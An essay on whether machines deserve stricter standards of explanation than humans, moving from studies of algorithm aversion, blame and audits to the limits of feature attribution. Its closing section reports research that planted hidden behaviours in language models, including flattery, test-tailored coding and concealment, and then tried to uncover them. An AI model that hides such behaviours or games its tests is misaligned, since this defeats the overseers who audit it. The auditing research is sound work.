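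Recent studies have not found a general preference for humans over algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants in a preregistered experiment to judge answers to economic questions. Some participants learned that the answers came from human economists, others that they came from AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the economists' answers. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports that most experiments on taking advice find either no difference or a preference for advice from algorithms.

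The finding that people lose trust after an error has held up better. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman describe four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. One was a direct replication of an influential algorithm aversion study, and it suggested that blatant mistakes account for part of the effect. Another used a large language model in a reasoning task. People relied on the model less after a blatant mistake than after one that was just as wrong but harder to spot. They similarly avoided another person who made the same blatant mistake.

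That result weakens the claim that people forgive humans for errors they would not forgive in machines. It also suggests that the kind of error matters. Refusing a loan to someone whose tax return shows enough income looks like a blatant mistake whether an officer or a model makes it. But these newer experiments measured whether people relied on a source or believed its answers, not whether they demanded more explanation from a chatbot than from a human expert.

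### How safe a self-driving car must be

People also require more of machines than of humans when their own safety is at stake. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies, asking some about a self-driving taxi and others about a taxi with a human driver. In the first study, of 1,745 people, only 11 percent of those asked about the self-driving taxi said they would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

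In the third study, 1,925 people stated the minimum level of safety they would accept, as a percentile of drivers. On average, they required a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent. The gap is about half a standard deviation, similar to the one for explanations in sentencing. Both levels are far above that of the average driver, partly because people think they drive well themselves. In the second study, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers.

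Shariff and colleagues tried to lower these demands by telling half the participants in the third study that most people overrate their abilities. Those participants rated themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for the rest, and demanded less of human taxi drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain the extra caution about machines.

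In the second study, however, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the least safe drivers in the country, while only one said they would accept a human driver that unsafe. All these answers were about hypothetical rides, and people may behave differently with a real car.

### Who gets the blame

Awad and Levine (2020) found that, in one important situation, people blamed machines less than humans after an accident. This suggests that people don't simply hold machines to a higher standard. The five studies described crashes in which a car hit pedestrians while a human and a machine shared control. One drove, and the other monitored and could intervene. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed each and, in most of the studies, how far each had caused the death.

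In some stories, only the human or only the machine made a mistake, such as swerving into a pedestrian when the car had been on a safe course. Participants put most of the blame on whichever had erred, and whether that was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. In other stories, the driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, and participants blamed the human more than the machine. The difference was about 17 points in the first two studies, with 786 and 382 people, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 who read realistic news reports. The human received more blame in all five studies, though the result from the national sample suggests that the effect may be small among the general public.

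People seem to blame a machine less when a human is also involved. In the second study, a machine driving alone received a blame score of 75.6, compared with 59.5 for the same failure when a human was monitoring it. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car have erred, and that manufacturers will then have too little reason to improve their designs. They expect similar patterns in fields such as medicine and law, but did not test this.

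The same thing could happen at the bank if the officer had to approve each of the model's refusals and signed this one without opening the tax return. The applicant might well blame him, and an inquiry that also blamed him would miss the form and the training examples. So people may demand more safety from a machine beforehand and still blame it less afterwards if there is a person to blame.

### Different uses for an explanation

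The participants in most of these experiments were members of the public, who have their own reasons for wanting explanations. The UK jurors said explanations help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct bias.

According to Nussberger and colleagues, some doctors have rejected AI systems because they could not see how the systems work. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* concludes that the public may value explainability in healthcare less than professionals often assume. A patient choosing between systems may reasonably want the one that is right most often, but a doctor who has to act on the output for a single scan must decide whether to overrule the system this time, and its average accuracy doesn't settle that. Hatherley defends interpretability against the charge, made by some writers, that favouring interpretable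 medical AI over more accurate systems is a "lethal prejudice".

Regulators have to judge a system across many decisions. At the bank, a regulator would want to know whether the model refuses freelancers as a group, which an accurate explanation of one refusal could not show. EU law gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This helps the applicant but does not replace a check of the whole system.

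An insurer needs to estimate how often the model will fail, how much each failure will cost and who will have to pay. It can estimate much of this from past claims without knowing how the model works, but a new model has no past claims. The insurer also has to consider many losses happening at once, because every branch uses the same model. Awad and Levine point out that manufacturers include the liability they expect in the price of a car, so uncertainty about who will be held responsible makes automated vehicles more expensive.

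Engineers want to know what to change, but they disagree about how much they need to understand. Some developers of self-driving cars treat a good enough accident record as proof of safety. Others also want to know why the car behaves as it does, since a good record on familiar roads may not carry over to new ones.

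## Is a higher standard for machines justified?

There are good reasons to hold some machines to a higher standard than people who make the same decisions. One model can repeat a mistake in every office that uses it, and investigators can test it in ways they cannot test a person. Requiring a full account of a model's inner workings for each decision is harder to justify, since nobody can give such an account of a judge or a loan officer.

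### The case for one standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make an influential case against a double standard. One of their targets was a UK House of Lords committee, which had concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks. The argument against such rules has four premises:

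1. Human deciders are opaque too. They can give reasons, but those reasons often do not show how they reached the decision.
2. People accept a human decision when the decider gives suitable reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, even in matters as serious as sentencing.
3. Learned systems can offer explanations of much the same kind.
4. An explanation that is good enough for a human decision is good enough for a machine's decision when the stakes are the same.

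If all four are true, a bank that can give the applicant reasons for the model's refusal does not also owe her an explanation of how the model works internally.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with psychological evidence that people often misreport their own reasons. They also note that appeal judges are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, although nobody can inspect how the trial judge formed that view.

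The second premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance uses the parts of a thing and how they work together, and the intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. An intentional explanation of the loan officer's decision is that he refused the applicant because he believed that she earned £30,000 and wanted to follow the bank's policy. Most people would accept this explanation without asking how his neurons produced the decision.

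Zerilli and colleagues support the third premise by listing kinds of statements that a program could produce about a learned system. A car insurer could tell a driver how much each factor, such as her age or her trips at night, raised or lowered her predicted risk. It could also tell her that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night. The statement that our applicant would have got her loan with an income of £45,000 is of the same kind.

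The fourth premise has limits. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, and object only to requiring that it describe a system's inner workings. They want regular performance checks on high-stakes decisions such as parole, whether a person or a machine makes them. They would probably accept stricter rules for machines that were far more accurate and less biased than people, because such rules could then get the best performance from them. But they knew of no one who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people, so they saw no similar case for stricter rules on explanation.

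They also reject the idea that machines need stricter rules because nobody can punish them. They say punishment corrects for motives that lead people astray, and that a machine has no such motives. This seems right for the bank's scoring formula, but it is less convincing for an agent, which can learn reward hacking during training.

### When the hidden part is riskier

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill attacks the fourth premise. He does not dispute that machines are as transparent as people, but he denies that this makes them transparent enough. He argues that people are opaque in a familiar way. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the hidden processes behind their decisions are fairly stable, uniform and safe. Machine learning systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.

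Hill borrows an example from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity, in which a machine turns the universe into paper clips as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions. Nothing hidden in a human mind, he says, would lead to that choice. In his more everyday example, people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque system could be racist in new ways that are better hidden.

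Hill is right that a model can be no less transparent than a person and still not be transparent enough. Anyone who accepts a person's reasons also relies on long experience of what people tend to leave out, which is a poor guide to a model. However, he offers no measurements of how uniform people are, and the physicians' disagreement over which hospital deaths were preventable suggests that human judgement varies a good deal. The bank's formula is also more stable than any officer. His objection is therefore strongest against large models that developers often replace. Even for those models, it shows a need for more assurance, which testing could provide as well as explanation.

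Other philosophers question the first premise, that people are just as opaque as machines. A person who gives a reason usually feels bound by it. If the officer says that he refused the applicant because freelance income is unstable, his colleagues will object when he approves the next freelancer, so he has an incentive to apply the same reason in later decisions. A program that generates explanations for a black box has no such effect on the black box. Feeling bound by their stated reasons may well make people's future decisions more predictable, but it does not help an inquiry into a past refusal, because a reason that the officer adopted afterwards did not cause the refusal.

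### When reasons do not explain the failure

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard, one of which is when the system's design is at fault. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation leaves out what an engineer most needs to know, which is that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than a brain, and so bear more responsibility for what it does.

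This also challenges the fourth premise, and the challenge succeeds for post-incident analysis. But engineers wrote the rules of the Boeing software, so they could trace the fault to a design choice, which may not be possible in a large learned system. Accident investigators also look beyond people's beliefs and aims when explaining their errors. The NTSB's inquiry into the Washington collision went beyond the instructor pilot's belief that he had the jet in sight. Holding machines to an equal standard would therefore already mean looking beyond their "beliefs" and "aims". Zerilli and colleagues have a better case for ordinary decisions, where the applicant mainly wants reasons she can check and contest.

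The other situation arises when no description in terms of beliefs and aims fits the system. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a "proper black box". Their example is a neural network that takes in 1,200 pixels and decides whether a picture contains a dog. One of its decisive features might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that formula. An engineer might find that turning the second pixel blue changes the answer for one picture. The same change might do nothing to the next picture, so the finding would not help anyone predict what the network will do. A second program could supply a simpler explanation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful.

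If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, the third premise is false for some systems, because those systems cannot give the kind of reasons that people give. The objection applies to the dog classifier but not to the bank's formula, in which the income box means income. They say that people can still explain a proper black box by its design, but this is doubtful. An engineer who has every weight in the network but cannot say what the weights represent does not have a usable explanation. The practical choice is then between not using the system and relying on tests of its performance.

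### Tested accuracy as a substitute

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that such tests are often the better guide in medicine. He contrasted medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why a design will hold. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

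*The Deception of Certainty* recounts that London also pointed to treatments based on causal theories that turned out to be wrong. In radical mastectomy, for example, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

If doctors' judgements are often opaque, and plausible explanations can be wrong, then choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could lead to avoidable deaths. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence that it benefits patients. He still wanted regulators to limit each model to the specific task on which it had proved accurate, and wanted trials to compare it with existing care before hospitals adopted it, however well it scored.

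London applied this to a well-known model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. The researchers who reported this preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. But somebody has to notice the difference, and testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal it, since asthma patients would do well in those records too. A readable model would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

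The best replies to London concern decisions where accuracy is not all that matters. *“Just” Accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether the hospital ranked her by need or by something it should have ignored. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a similar problem about withdrawing treatment that doctors believe can no longer help. Disputes often arise because it is unclear whether the real reason for withdrawing treatment is futility or rationing, and a black box may be poorly suited to clarifying this.

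*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* challenges London on the benefits to patients. It argues that if clinicians prefer systems they can interpret, that alone gives designers a reason to provide them. A more accurate tool does not help patients if doctors ignore it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

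London's argument is most persuasive for tasks such as reading scans, where doctors often learn the right answer later and can count the errors. It is weaker for the bank, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An accuracy figure also doesn't show why a particular case went wrong.

### A thousand officers or one model

Suppose a bank has 1,000 branches, each with one loan officer who handles 100 applications a year. For simplicity, assume every applicant deserves a loan. Each officer wrongly refuses 1 percent of applicants, at random and independently of the other officers. A second bank of the same size uses one model in all its branches. The model wrongly refuses everyone who combines a salary with freelance work, and these people make up 1 percent of applicants at every branch. Each bank receives 100,000 applications a year and makes about 1,000 wrong refusals.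 If every wrong refusal does the same damage, the average harm is equal.

Now imagine sending one randomly chosen application to all 1,000 branches of a bank, and let X be the number that refuse it. With n branches and an error rate of p, the average of X is np = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 for both banks, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the errors are linked. The spread around that average is very different:

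variance of X = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two branches. It is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.1 for the officers and 99.5 for the model. With the officers, almost every application would get between 1 and 20 refusals. With the model, 99 applications in 100 would get none, and the remaining one would get 1,000.

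The same correlation determines how useful a second opinion is. If one branch has wrongly refused an applicant, the chance that another branch will wrongly refuse them too is p + ρ(1 − p). The table adds a middle case, in which the officers share some bad habits, perhaps because they all took the same training course.

| | Independent officers (ρ = 0) | Officers with shared habits (ρ = 0.1) | One model (ρ = 1) |
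|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusals when one application goes to every branch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.6 | 99.5 |
| Of 1,000 people wrongly refused, number whom a second branch also refuses | 10 | 109 | 1,000 |

So the two banks do equal harm only if no rejected applicant tries again. The harm also falls on different people. Freelancers are 1 percent of applicants, so they receive about 10 of the officers' 1,000 wrong refusals in a year, but they receive all 1,000 of the model's, which shuts the whole group out of borrowing from that bank.

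Finding the cause of an error is also more useful when the error is the model's. Each officer makes about one wrong refusal a year, so an inquiry that finds the cause and corrects the officer prevents about one a year. An inquiry that leads to a successful repair of the model prevents 1,000. If each inquiry costs £5,000, the cost per wrong refusal prevented in the first year is £5,000 at the bank that uses officers and £5 at the bank that uses the model. The model's error is also easier to reproduce. If an auditor submitted ten test files from freelancers, the model would refuse all ten, while the officers would have a 90 percent chance of getting every one right. However, a bad repair to the model would also affect every branch at once.

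Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that one algorithm can decide for millions of people. They answered that a supreme court can too, and that higher stakes call for a higher standard whoever is deciding. This does not fully address the example of the two banks, which decide on the same number of people and make the same number of mistakes, but differ because the model's mistakes are linked. People can make linked mistakes too. If head office sent all 1,000 officers a written rule to ignore freelance income, their mistakes would be just as concentrated, and the rule would deserve the same scrutiny as the model.

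### Machines can be easier to audit

Zerilli and colleagues had not encountered the claim that algorithms could be more transparent than people, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) make a version of it in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*. They accept that algorithms, as currently used, can increase the risk of discrimination, but argue that discrimination by people is very hard to detect and that an algorithm requires a far more specific account of the decision than people usually give. Someone has to choose what it predicts, which records it learns from and which inputs it receives, and an investigator with access can examine each choice.

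If a loan applicant suspects sex discrimination, the bank can change the entries in her file that tend to differ between men and women and compare the model's scores, a test it cannot run on a loan officer. This advantage depends on rules that require the bank to keep the model and its data and to let someone examine them.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year. The researchers had access to records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. They also knew what its developers had trained it to predict.

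The health system automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The bias came from the algorithm's objective, which was to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm did not receive race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their need.

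To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, which isolated the cause more cleanly than most studies of human judgement can. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

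A second opinion is worth less when the person giving it starts from the model's score. Doctors had a chance to correct the bias, because the health system asked them to consider patients with scores in the top 45 percent. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

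These results complicate the arguments of both Zerilli and London. An intentional explanation, such as that the algorithm "judged" a patient to have little need, would have been misleading because the algorithm predicted costs. A report of its accuracy would also have been misleading if the test had measured costs. London's rule of testing a model on the task it will perform could have exposed the bias, but only if the testers had measured illness. The researchers found the cause without interpreting the model's weights, because they knew its objective and could compare its scores with patients' health.

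Obermeyer and colleagues say they had a rare opportunity to examine a commercial health-care algorithm, since companies usually keep such algorithms secret. That secrecy is a good reason to require more of a bank's lending model than of its loan officer, at least in record-keeping and access. The bank can give an auditor the model's objective and training examples, but it has nothing comparable for the officer.

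Auditors can also narrow their search to what is easy to measure. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions. He notes that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let independent auditors check whether the software predicts how well people do the job. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that did this equally across sexes and ethnic groups could pass a bias audit.

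Narayanan is also concerned about people who have no way to appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and without giving them a chance to contest the accusation. The scandal over one such system led the Dutch prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021. A bias audit might have shown whether the system accused some groups more often than others, but it would not have given anyone a way to correct their file.

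## Why is a failure hard to trace inside a large trained model?

Researchers traced the health-care algorithm's racial bias to its objective without reading its weights. That approach does not work when nobody knows what a model has learned to respond to. An investigator may then have every weight in a large neural network and still be unable to tell which ones produced the failure.

### One behaviour, many parameters

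Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that has learned to mark down anyone who ticks the box for other work. This penalty lowers our applicant's estimated chance of repayment from 0.82, which would have got her the loan, to 0.76. In the old formula, a penalty like this would have been a single weight, but in the network it is spread evenly across 1,000 paths through the layers.

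Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant because of the combined effect of 1,000 paths. Switching off any one path moves the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point and the bank still refuses her, so no single path passes the but-for test. Testing the paths in pairs would take 499,500 trials, and none would reverse the refusal. An engineer who knew all 1,000 paths could switch them off together, but the network may use the same paths to judge other applicants, whose scores would then change too.

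### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Engineers then measure the model's accuracy on records kept out of training, and models trained with different seeds often do equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on such a test. These models may behave very differently in other conditions.

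One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. It has two parameters, the rate β at which infected people infect others and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early weeks equally well. At the peak, however, 30 percent of the population has the disease in the first version and 4.5 percent in the second.

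D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained a standard image-recognition network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the models averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, whose performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

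If freelancers are rare in the bank's records, ten equally accurate credit models trained from different random seeds could treat them in ten different ways. An inquiry into one bad model might correctly conclude that another seed would have prevented the refusal of a freelancer's loan. The seed is then a but-for cause, but it is useless as a root cause because no engineer can tell in advance which seeds are good. A more useful finding is that the bank could not distinguish the good models from the bad ones with its accuracy test.

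Retraining a model several times can help to distinguish a failure caused by an underspecified training process from one that the data makes almost inevitable. If a fault appears in all ten of ten retrained models, the data is the likelier cause, but if it appears in only three, the process is probably underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so any accurate model would tend to use them.

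### Different answers to the same question

Unlike the bank's formula, a language model may give different answers to the same input. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent has a 3 percent chance of drafting the letter without opening the tax return. Over 400 files, it will skip about 12 returns, and an investigator who reruns one of those files will probably see the agent open the return.

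Engineers can turn off this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the output may still vary because computers round numbers. With three digits of precision, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

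Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that answers vary, and rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. If the company is right, the applicant's result may depend on how many other people were using the server at the time, but a supplier that had recorded the whole batch could reproduce the result exactly on the same hardware and software.

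In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models, with random choice turned off, in 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. In one example, the token "know" was more probable than "have" in one setting (49.75 to 43.91 percent), but "have" was slightly more probable in another (46.65 to 46.64 percent). Each token depends on those before it, so one early switch can change all the reasoning that follows. Two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points, and more precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation.

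Repeatable answers take longer to produce. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 61.5 percent slowdown with Thinking Machines Lab's method and an average slowdown of 34 percent with LMSYS's own version.

### Many changes in one release

Suppose the supplier of the bank's agent releases a version with different training examples, a different objective, new standing instructions and a new tool for opening attachments, and the agent starts to skip tax returns. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 tests, and ten changes would take 1,024. Undoing one change at a time takes fewer tests, but it won't reveal the cause if two of the changes are each enough to make the agent skip the return, because one will still be in place whenever the other is undone.

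The supplier can restore the old instructions or the old tool in minutes, but it cannot easily remove one training change from the finished weights, so it may have to retrain the model without that change. The new model may behave differently because of its random seed as well as the missing change, and separating the two effects takes several training runs for each combination of changes. For a very large model, that may cost too much to attempt.

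### Scoring the inputs

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by leaving the parameters alone and using feature attribution to score the inputs. A common approach uses Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. The investigator chooses a baseline, such as a typical applicant, and switches the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to those of the person who was refused. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when that input switches, taken over every possible order. For input i, it is

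φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's.

Suppose the bank's network now marks people down only if they have both freelance work and a recent house move, as our applicant does. Its estimates are as follows.

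| | No recent move | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| No freelance work | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Freelance work | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The baseline is an applicant with neither freelance work nor a move. Adding freelance work before the move doesn't change the estimate, and adding it after the move lowers the estimate by 0.06. The Shapley value of freelance work is the average over these two possible orders, (0 − 0.06)/2 = −0.03. The move also gets −0.03, so together the two values account for the whole drop of 0.06.

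Without freelance work, the applicant's estimate would rise to 0.82, above the cut-off of 0.80, and she would get the loan. She might instead infer that it would rise by only 0.03, to 0.79, and still fall below the cut-off. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the investigator compares her with someone who has freelance work but has not moved, her freelance work gets a score of 0 and her move gets −0.06.

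### A limit on what the scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

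The theorem concerns questions about nearby inputs, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's estimate. An investigator who answers from the attribution alone has a lowest chance of being right across all models where the estimate rises, and another across all models where it falls. Under the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

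The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, that part of the baseline lies outside the range in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

Suppose two networks take income as their only input, and both give 0.70 at a baseline of £20,000 and 0.76 at £30,000. Any complete attribution method then gives income a score of +0.06 in both. But in one network the estimate is still rising at £30,000, while in the other it peaked at £27,000 and is falling. A small pay rise would help the applicant under the first network and hurt her under the second, and she cannot tell from the attribution which would happen.

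The theorem does not apply to linear models, such as the sum inside the bank's original formula, where attribution gives the right answer. It also describes the worst case, so attribution might work better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of which covered credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

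They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on slightly different inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of a certain size involving ten pixels more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The bank would need far fewer runs to check one income box.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to the same predictions. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, they compared each method's list of the 11 most important words, and most pairs of methods gave fewer than one word in ten the same rank. On images, two methods that score whole regions agreed on 95 percent of the top regions, but the rankings from two methods that score single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

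Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal. In 86 percent of responses to a later survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. Some disagreement is legitimate, because the methods define importance differently. But a bank that can choose among six methods can pick the explanation that suits it.

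A more recent test suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the models. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained 90 networks to recognise nine diagnoses from heart traces, using ten seeds for each diagnosis, and applied 12 attribution methods. Methods based on different principles agreed little. Even with the same method, the average correlation between networks that differed only in their seed was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. Equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the trace, in which case a faithful method would give different results for each.

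Consistency does not prove that a method is faithful either. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, with an average correlation of 0.82, but its results still partly resembled the originals after the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. The results therefore cannot have depended entirely on what the network had learned.

Even an accurate score of how much a model relies on an input can mislead an auditor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods, including Shapley values, give weight to inputs with no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose salaries include an allowance for expensive cities, and a lending model uses the applicant's city to subtract it. City might then get a high score even if people in every city repay equally well, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is biased against certain cities when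 it is only adjusting the salaries.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

Other tools examine activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an input. These tools are hard to test on natural failures because nobody knows what caused them. Researchers therefore deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether an investigator can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to disclose it. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under test and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run,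 and the run was a success if any was right.

| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format, from prompts that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
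| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely from outside the model. Tools that read or alter activations helped only with some models. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. When that training was stronger, they did slightly worse than chat alone. In the hardest group, where models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

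Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. When the investigator had the raw-text tool without a helper, it left the tool unused in two thirds of runs. In another case, the planted fault was to write programs tailored to the tests they had to pass. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into patterns that people can label, picked out a pattern related to programming contests, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the fault. Altering activations to encourage honesty led models to report faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might close some of the gap between producing evidence and using it.

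Investigators have done better when they could compare a model with its earlier version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The difference revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified it, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

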